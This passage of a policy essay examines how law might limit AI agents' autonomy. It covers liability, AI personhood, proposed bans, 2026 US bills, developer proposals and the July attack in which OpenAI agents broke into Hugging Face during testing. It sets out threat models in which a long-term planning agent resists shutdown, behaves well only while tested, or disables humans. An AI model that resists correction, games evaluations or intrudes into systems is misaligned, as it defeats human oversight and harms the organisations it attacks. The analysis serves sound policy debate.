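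Counting only bans misses most of what the law does about autonomy, but not every rule is a limit. There are many more rules about driverless cars than there were twenty years ago, and there are also many more driverless cars on the roads.

The difference between the fields may come from how easily people can measure a machine's performance. Regulators can compare crashes per mile for driverless taxis and human drivers, and a trading firm knows its losses by the evening. Judging whether a machine was right to dismiss somebody is much harder. People who lose a job or a treatment may also want a person to hear them out, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes. If this explanation is right, more fields will open to machines as measurement improves, and rules requiring human decisions will survive mainly where people care who makes the decision as well as how good it is.

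### Could an agent answer for itself?

All of these rules require a person or company to answer for the machine. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make the more radical proposal that sufficiently advanced AI systems be allowed to make contracts, hold property and bring claims for damages in their own names, as corporations do. Their reason is human safety, so the proposal doesn't depend on whether the systems are conscious.

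Salib and Goldstein imagine future systems that pursue long-term goals people don't share. Humans would then have reason to switch such a system off, and the system would have reason to disable humans first. Like Alder and Birch, the two sides would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by attacking even though both would be better off at peace.

Salib and Goldstein would give both AI systems and people something to lose, instead of using a fine. If an AI system can sell its work, keep the payment and sue a customer who cheats it, it earns more with every year of peace, and people gain from its work too. A right not to be harmed needlessly, like the one many countries give animals, would have little effect because it creates no trade.

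The proposal works only if the AI system expects to gain more from trade than from taking what it wants. That is plausible for a system roughly as capable as people, which would need them for many things, but less so for one that could soon do everything itself. Property would also give the system resources to use if it came into conflict with people. No current agent fits the description well, since people still choose its final goals, and the computing-bill agent has nothing to buy with a salary.

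Some American states have already denied legal personhood to AI: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The statutes also name things such as animals and natural features, so legislators were partly reacting to campaigns for the rights of rivers and lakes.

These laws hardly limit autonomy. A firm in Utah may let an agent trade, hire and rent servers as before, but it can't make the agent a legal person that takes the blame, so somebody else must remain responsible. Even a ban on personhood for software may not stop software from controlling a legal person. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law would let a person set up a limited liability company, bind it by agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving the program in control. Courts have not endorsed this.

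### The agent that belongs to no field

A general agent can work in many regulated fields, or in none. Suppose the manager next tells the agent to cut the firm's total costs. It ranks staff for dismissal, trades currency to protect the firm from changes in exchange rates, and books driverless lorries. Regulators of employment, finance and transport could each examine one part, but none is responsible for examining the decision that links them, such as dismissing the drivers because driverless lorries are cheap this month. Renting servers, which started the trouble, has no regulator of its own.

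Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, explain why field regulators may struggle even within their own fields. Rules for banks or online platforms depend on the regulated firm understanding its risks and being able to control them. With an agent, this knowledge is split among several companies. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, another company may adapt it, and the firm using it knows the task but perhaps not the weaknesses. Some risks arise only when the parts are combined. A bank supervisor can punish the bank but may have no authority over the developer whose model caused the error. A 2026 review for Britain's financial regulator, which they quote, identifies a potential gap between the results of AI decisions and regulators' ability to find who is responsible.

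Driverless cars avoid much of this problem because officials test the whole vehicle for one activity. Nobody can test a general agent for every job a customer might give it. The problem grows when agents from different companies deal with each other. Blycha and colleagues suggest that agents might cooperate unlawfully to reach a shared goal, for example by fixing prices. Existing technical systems can confirm that an agent had permission to connect, but they can't establish who is legally responsible for it. Blycha and colleagues propose a registry of their own design that would tie every agent to a legal person. This gives them an interest in the problem looking large, but their examples don't depend on the registry.

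The best reply is that general law covers what falls between fields. Contract law already determines who pays the server bill, and negligence law covers careless use of anything. Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with the firm using the agent and extend regulation to the developers and intermediaries who shape the risk. That would repair field regulation without replacing it. Congress could also pass a liability rule that applies in every field. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes Representative Trahan's discussion draft of the CLAIM Act, which would let people sue developers in federal court when an AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it. Senators Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act is narrower and addresses hacking.

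Trahan's test applies to whatever the agent does, whether trading, hiring or breaking into a server. If a human assistant would have broken the law by doing the same thing, the developer could be liable. Courts would have to decide what the imaginary human knew and intended, since the same act can be a crime or an honest mistake. The test probably wouldn't cover the computing-bill agent, because an assistant who overspends on a company card hasn't necessarily broken any law.

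The reply is weakest when an agent does harm before anyone has put it to use in a field. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when they had no customer and were not doing any licensed activity. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators are right to focus on how people use AI, with exceptions such as transparency about its development. They expect a system that takes instructions too literally to fail at minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, but the attack on Hugging Face did harm while the agents were still being tested. Liability can make a developer pay afterwards if the damage is small enough to pay for and the agent still has an owner a court can find.

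## The case for a prohibition set in advance

Liability and field rules both depend on somebody still controlling the machine, or at least on a court being able to make somebody pay for what it did. Some researchers expect neither condition to hold for the most capable systems. They argue that if nobody could stop such a system once it was running, the only useful law would be one that kept developers from building it.

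### Why the limit would have to come first

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues, including the prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out this argument in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). The article concerns "long-term planning agents", systems that choose the plan they estimate will best serve a goal over a long period. Developers could build one by reinforcement learning, in which a system receives a numerical reward for doing well and learns to act in ways that increase its reward.

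Suppose a developer trains the computing-bill agent this way and rewards it for every month of low bills. If the agent plans only one month ahead, the possibility that the manager might replace it next year hardly affects its plans. But an agent planning twenty years ahead would treat the manager as an obstacle, because the manager could end the rewards by setting a new target or switching it off. If the agent could prevent that, it would have a reason to, even if it had no feelings about the manager and no wish to survive for its own sake.

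Cohen and colleagues think that testing, the usual way regulators deal with dangerous products, would fail for long-term planning agents. An agent capable enough to recognise a test would behave well until it was over, since it would lose later rewards if it failed. A test that gave the agent a real opportunity to take control would be more informative but dangerous. They therefore propose that the law forbid developers to build these agents above a certain level of capability, and that governments strictly control the resources needed to build them.

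A legislature that forbids something harmless can repeal the ban ten years later, but a later vote will not help if it has permitted a system that nobody can stop.

The asymmetry is real but smaller than it looks, because a long ban could also do harm that no repeal would undo. For example, people could die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure. Amodei, who started out as a biologist, says he joined the field because he hoped for faster medical research. Supporters of a ban can answer that a permanent loss of control would be far worse than a delay, which is hard to dispute unless the chance of losing control is tiny.

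The case for a prohibition therefore depends heavily on how likely such an agent is. Cohen and colleagues show what a sufficiently capable long-term planner would have reason to do, but not that current methods will produce one. Today's agents run on language models that first learned to predict text, and their later reinforcement training usually rewards finishing a task rather than pursuing a goal for decades. This is only partly reassuring, because developers keep giving agents longer tasks.

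### From rising risk to a ban

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face apply a broader version of the argument to ordinary agents. They grade agents by how far the model determines what the program does. At the lowest level, the model processes text without affecting the program's next step. At higher levels, it chooses between branches of the program, calls tools, or decides whether the program continues. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

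They then compared benefits and risks at each level for values such as privacy, accuracy and safety, and concluded that the risks to people grow as people give up control. In one of their examples, American computers falsely reported in 1980 that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by checking other warning systems, but a system with full authority to respond might not have checked them.

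*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of autonomy, the highest being AI that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. It gives twelve arguments against building AI at that level and replies to six counterarguments. It accepts that autonomous AI has many benefits and objects only to the highest level.

The three papers would forbid different machines. Many coding agents on sale in 2026 write and run their own code, which brings them close to full autonomy as Mitchell and colleagues define it. Under Adewumi and colleagues' definition, none of these agents is fully autonomous as long as people choose the final goals. Cohen and colleagues' ban would not cover the computing-bill agent, because it is not capable enough, no matter how little anyone supervises it.

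Even with an agreed definition, rising risk alone does not justify a ban. The invented figures below show what the computing-bill agent might save the firm each month and what its mistakes might cost on average, in thousands of dollars.

| When the agent must ask | Saving | Expected loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every step | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Before opening any account | 6 | 1 | 5 |
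| Before spending more than $1,000 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Never | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The risk rises with every row, and the firm does best to stop short of full autonomy. If better software halves the loss in the last row to 2.5, the risk still rises with every row, but an agent that never asks becomes the best choice, with a net gain of 7.5. Drivers likewise accept more risk for a greater benefit when they travel at 100 km/h instead of 20.

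Anyone who wants to ban full autonomy has to show that the last step towards it adds very little benefit or a different kind of danger. Cohen and colleagues describe such a danger. If never asking for approval also brought a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of a disaster costing $100 million, the expected loss would rise by $10,000 a month, and the agent would no longer be worth running. The firm might run it anyway, because most of that cost would fall on other people. This is a good reason to have a law instead of leaving the decision to firms, though nobody knows how to estimate the probability of such a disaster.

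Risk doesn't always rise with autonomy. A car that nearly drives itself can be more dangerous than a fully automated one, because the person supervising it may stop paying attention. A small program that writes and runs its own code on a sealed computer is very autonomous but almost harmless. The arguments support a ban on systems that combine autonomy with great capability and wide access much better than they support a ban on autonomy itself.

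### The bills before Congress

Few of the bills proposed in Congress in 2026 would ban anything. The table sorts the main bills by the kind of limit they would set. Where a penalty cell is empty, the accounts cited here describe no penalty, but the bill may still have one.

| Bill and sponsors | Kind of limit | Coverage | Penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538): Sanders, Casar | Ban, plus a temporary pause | Superintelligence; the pause covers advanced AI development | | Introduced in both houses |
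| Human Control Over AI Act: Khanna | Ban on self-improving AI, going by Khanna's demands in September | AI that improves itself beyond human control | Khanna wants civil and criminal liability | Not passed |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917): Lieu, Moran | Built-in stop duty | Developers of advanced AI | | Introduced 23 July |
| SAFE AI Act: Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Safety standards, halting power, limits on pace, liability rule | Frontier models, including in-house use | Civil penalties | Discussion draft |
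| MONITOR Act: Schiff | Licence | Release of advanced models | | Introduced in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act (July version H.R. 9925): Trahan, with Obernolte on the July version | Outside audits, halting power | Frontier developers | Civil or criminal, in the July version | Trahan has published a revision |
| AI Agent Accountability Act: Hawley, Murphy | Liability rule | Hacking by agents | Liability for developers | Not passed |
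| Stop Rogue AI Act: Gottheimer, Lawler | Federal guidelines | Organisations that use agents | | Announced 9 September |

The Sanders–Casar bill comes closest to a prohibition set in advance. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. The sponsors' summary defines this as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate people, for instance by overthrowing the US government. Courts may find this definition hard to apply. The ban also depends on what a system can do and does not mention how much it does unsupervised. It would therefore outlaw a superintelligent system that asked permission before every step, but would let the computing-bill agent go on renting servers.

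Representative Ro Khanna wants to restrict the process that might lead to superintelligence. In September he called for a ban on self-improving AI that could exceed human capability and escape control, along with mandatory liability and criminal penalties, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). He wrote "pause" in his post but said "ban" in the accompanying video. Unlike a ban, a pause needs some condition for ending it.

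The AI Kill Switch Act would let companies build whatever advanced AI they like as long as they maintain ways to suspend it or shut it down, including by cutting off users. According to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), they would also have to report incidents to the government and draw up a scale of responses, from slowing a system down to stopping it completely. The bill's sponsor, Ted Lieu, complained that the Commerce Department had needed to use an export law to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from the public. Senator John Kennedy planned a kill-switch bill of his own in September.

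The bills written about agents are milder. Hawley and Murphy's bill would make developers pay for some hacking by their agents. The Stop Rogue AI Act would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to write guidelines on how organisations can discover the agents on their systems, verify who built them and monitor what they do. The guidelines might help the finance manager's firm learn about the three accounts sooner, but they would not require anyone to approve the accounts.

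Congress was considering compulsory testing before the incidents of 2026. A 2025 bill by Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would make developers submit any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to the Department of Energy before releasing it. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the tests would look for loss of control and "scheming behavior", among other things, and developers who refused would face steep daily fines. Cohen and colleagues would presumably object that an agent capable of scheming might also be able to pass the tests.

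*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, Transformer, 4 December 2026) compares the three most comprehensive proposals, the SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would arrange evaluations of advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws.

The bills differ in how much officials decide beforehand. MONITOR would require companies to obtain a licence before releasing an advanced model. FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards and would rely mainly on independent organisations to check developers. SAFE would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before any use, even internal use. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

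Senator Adam Schiff, MONITOR's sponsor, defends federal oversight with much the same reasoning as in the Alder and Birch example, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

FRONTIER has changed the most. It grew out of a draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June, which would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. It defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The listed causes included harmful autonomous action without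 meaningful human oversight, so the draft came close to regulating self-direction, but only where the possible harm exceeded those thresholds.

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote on a combined package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). But *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators said none of the AI bills was moving. Bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, which Democrats will control.

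### How SAFE could forbid automated AI research

Several of these bills would let officials stop a dangerous model. SAFE could also limit recursive self-improvement, the process that produces such a model by using AI systems to build more capable successors with less and less human work.

If a laboratory needed twelve months to build a model, and each model halved the time needed to build the next, later models would take six months, three months, six weeks and so on. The total would never reach two years, however many models it built. No real laboratory could keep this up, because training takes time and chips are scarce. But even a few halvings worry people, because they would leave researchers much less time to study each model before it helped build another.

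SAFE would give powers over this process to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already works voluntarily with leading developers. CAISI could make a company set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing its models. A bound on growth might let each new model exceed the last by only a certain amount on agreed tests. A bound on inputs might cap the computing power a laboratory uses to build its next model, which inspectors could measure more easily than growth in capabilities.

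CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". It might rule that a person must choose the research questions and approve every large training run. Fully automated research would then be illegal, because no person does either, even though the Act never mentions a ban. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect forbid such research. Under this rule, AI systems could still write the code and run the experiments. On the five-level scale of autonomy, a research agent whose user approves the major steps would probably be lawful, and one whose user only observes would not.

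The Act would authorize this ban but not impose it. CAISI, under a Commerce Secretary who answers to the president, would have to decide that the ban was needed. It would also have to keep the researchers' approval from becoming a formality.

Timing is the bill's biggest problem for Hashim and colleagues. The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt models that already look dangerous, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill early in 2027, that would be the second half of 2028. The limits on pace, which come closest to what Cohen and colleagues want, would probably be among the last parts to apply.

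### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

The heads of two leading developers published proposals on 30 November 2026. Amodei proposed a law, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it in-house, and before they release it. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and independent evaluators would have nearly as much access as an employee. The authorities could block a model's release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk, or if its safety had not kept up with its abilities.

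Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help improve its successor. The wait would apply only to models much more capable than earlier ones. Amodei says AI can't yet build its own successors without people but may be able to soon, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

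In the halving example, the wait would set a minimum time between generations. Even if building a model took no time, a laboratory could produce at most six generations a year with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. Anthropic's trial period of 14 days would allow 26. SAFE's bounds on growth could limit how much better each generation was, but the wait wouldn't. A laboratory might also avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as "much more capable". Amodei would let the responsible agency extend the wait, and unless the law capped the extensions, an agency could turn the wait into a ban.

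Anthropic has already slowed down a little. It moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January, a delay that Amodei calls substantial because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, which suggests that investors didn't mind the delay, though they may have been reacting to something else in the essay.

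Six weeks earlier, Anthropic was asking for much less. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft bill the company had shown to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause losses above $1 billion. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for the order, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, whereas the November essay would let states go further than federal law in most areas.

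The draft turned a framework that Anthropic had published in June into legal language. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the framework covered only developers who train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories had yet caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A judge could act before such damage occurred, but the government would have to prove that a disaster was imminent without a past one to cite as evidence.

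In an essay OpenAI published, Altman and Brockman propose limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. They say that a system far beyond human understanding might be beyond control even if its goals were perfectly human-friendly. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the main question at the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor the model.

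Like the Sanders–Casar ban, this would cap how capable a system may be. But the cap would move, and the laboratories would agree on it among themselves. Altman wrote in a post reported by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should be. The essay doesn't explain how society would decide this without a law.

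Altman and Brockman would measure intelligence mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten every time, its perplexity is 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that the score is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would also be a poor measure of self-direction, because the same model, with the same perplexity, can answer one question at a time or run a firm's purchasing unattended.

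### Critics of the developers' plans

People who want a full ban think Amodei's plan would leave the main danger in place. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that AI safety experts expected the plan not to stop the most dangerous advances. Casar answered the essay the same day: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." These critics have a point if Cohen and colleagues are right about testing, because most of Amodei's plan relies on evaluators noticing problems, and a waiting period helps only if people can discover the danger during it.

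In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts that its audits would constrain companies. He says a company could write a risk report to satisfy the law while relying on a different document internally, and that Anthropic has already done something like this under California's SB 53. He also thinks the evaluators now inside the laboratories have less access than the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

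Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. Amodei's first objection to a pause, that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, would then no longer apply. He would have to rely on AI's benefits and on his belief that people can build it safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation for that belief in the essay.

Anthropic's October draft drew sharper criticism. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replies that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He says some members of Congress are reluctant to pass a bill that puts no restraint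 on state or federal regulation, and he promises to make clearer that states would keep an important role. Mowshowitz answers that the text a company circulates is the text it is asking for. His argument is stronger, because members of Congress would naturally treat the company's draft as the most it would demand.

Other critics suspect the developers of protecting themselves. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, says that rules for laboratories with large legal teams would let those laboratories write the rules and keep others out. Part of this charge is weak, because a rule that covers only companies with $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending places no burden on a start-up until it has grown very large. A waiting period also holds back whichever company has just pulled ahead, while its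 rivals keep working. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, just as Anthropic was postponing its own.

A cap on capability would protect incumbents better than a waiting period would. If no company may exceed a certain level, newcomers can catch up with the leaders but can't overtake them with a better model, and the leaders already have the customers. The charge of protecting incumbents therefore fits Altman and Brockman's proposed cap more closely than Amodei's waiting period, especially since the laboratories would set the cap themselves.

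Le Pogam's other objection is more serious. He says that Amodei devotes pages to making AI behave and none to the officials who would have the power to halt it. Anthropic has reason to take this seriously, since the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. An official with broad power to halt models could use it to punish a company that had offended the president.

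A judge would be some protection against that, which may be why the October draft required one. But the draft also required proof that the harm was imminent. Cohen and colleagues want the law to act before anyone builds the machine, when there is no model to test and no imminent harm to prove.

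## Do incidents turn into law?

Several of the bills before Congress appeared within weeks of the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, so incidents evidently lead to proposals. People who expect public alarm to bring strict law must also show that visible failures lead to limits companies have to obey. The incidents of 2026 are an early test of that claim, and older accidents give some idea of how long such limits take to arrive.

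### Focusing events

In the 1980s the political scientist John Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that makes a government attend to a problem it had neglected. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defined the term more exactly, as a sudden and fairly rare event that does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, with the harm falling mainly on a particular place or group. The public learns of the event at almost the same time as officials, so nobody in government or industry can quietly settle on an explanation first.

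Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events because many of them change very little. An event is more likely to lead to change if organised groups are ready to use it. When the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, environmental groups had a company to blame, and Congress had been arguing about oil-spill liability for about fourteen years. It passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. Hurricanes give campaigners no company to blame, and few people campaign about them between storms.

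An event is more likely to change the law when there is a clear victim, a named culprit, a proposal already drafted, and an authority able to act. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, a federal law that covers AI-made content, had all four. It was the only enacted law that Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected topics, listed in August. The Act prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Its best-known campaigner was a Texas teenager whose classmate had circulated fake nude pictures of her in October 2023, nineteen months before the president signed it. But the Act concerns what people publish and, as RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* points out, doesn't directly regulate AI systems or their development.

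### From the July breach to the December deadlines

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part in it on 21 July. On 30 July, Anthropic revealed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Meta and Google also disclosed incidents, and the online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, was breached. The table lists the main American responses.

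| Date in 2026 | Response | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Representatives Lieu and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Bill, still in committee in late November |
| 4 August | The White House meets developers about rules for frontier models | Voluntary framework |
| Early September | California enacts SB 813 and AB 1405, on independent assessors and auditors | State law, with deadlines in 2028 and 2029 |
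| 10 September | Senator Hawley sends OpenAI 16 questions about the breach | Senate inquiry |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary |
| 29 September | President Trump signs Executive Order 14434 | Binds federal agencies only |
| 4 October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | Government task force |
| October | Senators Warner, Schatz and Kim introduce a risk-management bill | Bill |
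| 5 November | The Justice Department announces its own task force | Coordinates enforcement of existing law |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Claim under existing law, undecided |
| 3 December | The Accord's signatories agree dates for audits and controls | Voluntary |

California passed the only new laws in the table. Legislators introduced both bills in February 2025, before the breach, so it can't have been the original reason for them, though it may have made them easier to sign. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, explains that SB 813 provides for independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, while AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires a kill switch. Two years earlier, the legislature had passed a bill that did, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

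The EU's Omnibus, which postponed the AI Act's stop-button requirement, entered into force six days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The European Commission had proposed it the previous November, so it was not a response to the breach, but the breach did not delay it.

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of whether it would apply to an incident like the one at Hugging Face. The bill covers incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. Two days is little time to draft a bill, so the sponsors had probably written most of the text before the disclosure, with a different kind of accident in mind.

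Other proposals also predated the breach. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law on 2 June (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*), a day after the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI. Two days later, Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, described the House draft that became the FRONTIER Act. Congress therefore had proposals to work with before anyone had heard of the attack.

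The main bipartisan effort in the Senate began with a resignation. LaCasse relays a report that Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were negotiating a safety bill largely because Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving models might end in human extinction. People close to the talks thought the bill was the only realistic chance of a safety law before the midterms. Coxon's resignation hurt nobody, which makes it an odd focusing event by Birkland's definition, but an insider's warning is much easier to follow than a technical report on a cyberattack.

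On 15 September Thune, the Senate majority leader, said he didn't know whether the bill would gain support, and his deputy, John Barrasso, said nothing was close to a vote, according to Roll Call. The next day Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, called the window for action before the elections "essentially shut". The Warner bill followed in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026). By early December there was still no clear agreement on which core ideas could go into a final law, WPXI reported.

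### What the companies promised

The White House acted faster than Congress, but it only asked companies for promises. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes the August meeting as an attempt to end confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models. Officials gave a few companies an outline of a voluntary security framework but did not publish the details. LaCasse reports that more than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked for the framework's release, and that the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to get it. An unpublished framework does little for a frightened public, because outsiders cannot check whether companies follow it.

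Signatories of the public Accord of 29 September agreed to review risks internally, bring in outside auditors and have their boards independently examine the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the Accord "a start". The executive order of the same day did less. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", puts no obligations on private parties and contains no penalties. The order also asked for a new statutory definition to be drafted within 60 days, though only Congress could adopt it.

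Trump then put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) says the announcement came the week after the president met the heads of the AI companies.

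According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the founding memorandum of the Justice Department's task force directs it to coordinate cases against people who misuse AI, such as foreign agents and fraudsters, and to advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". That mandate is a poor fit for cases in which an AI agent breaks into a company without being told to.

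On 3 December the administration and the signatories agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By the same day, the companies are to announce a process for controls that ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which nearly describes the attack on Hugging Face. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then. Because the Accord is voluntary, a company can miss a date without breaking the law, though it would be breaking a promise to the president.

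The promises could still carry some legal weight. Arnold & Porter note that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that never signed. In a negligence case, a court asks what a careful developer would have done. Once six leading developers have outside auditors, a seventh without one will find it harder to claim that it took reasonable care. Turning an incident into a legal limit this way is slow and requires a victim to sue.

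The Accord may also have made a statute less likely for a while. Two weeks before the signing, Speaker Johnson had said that the companies could police themselves, and his party could now point to the Accord when voters were worried. It is hard to know how much this mattered, because Congress had already run out of time before the elections.

### Three older accidents

| Event | First binding order | New law or general rule | Time from event to law or rule |
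|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide: withdrawal in West Germany, November 1961 | None needed in the US, where the drug had no approval | Drug law, 10 October 1962 | Ten and a half months |
| Three Mile Island: reactor accident, 28 March 1979 | Within two months | Emergency-planning rule, August 1980 | Nearly 17 months |
| Boeing 737 MAX: second crash, 10 March 2019 | Three days | Aircraft certification law, 27 December 2020 | More than 21 months |

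Thalidomide, a sedative that many doctors outside the United States prescribed for morning sickness, caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 babies. Few of the victims were American because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve the drug. The *Washington Post* reported her refusal on 15 July 1962, and twelve weeks later President Kennedy signed a law that made companies prove a drug worked before they could sell it.

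Congress could move that fast because Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959 and had a bill waiting. He was concerned about high prices and useless medicines, but thalidomide was inexpensive and worked as a sedative. Legislators dropped most of his measures on prices and passed much of the rest unanimously. The accident prompted them to vote, but what they passed came largely from the existing bill. A serious AI accident could likewise lead legislators to pass whichever bill was already available, even one that would not have prevented the accident.

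Like the thalidomide case, the breach of 2026 involved stalled bills and, at least for Americans, a sense of narrow escape. But in 1962 newspapers could print photographs of injured children. Kennedy's law also strengthened an existing requirement, in place since 1938, that companies submit new drugs to the FDA. By contrast, a frontier developer in the United States needs no general permission to train or release a model.

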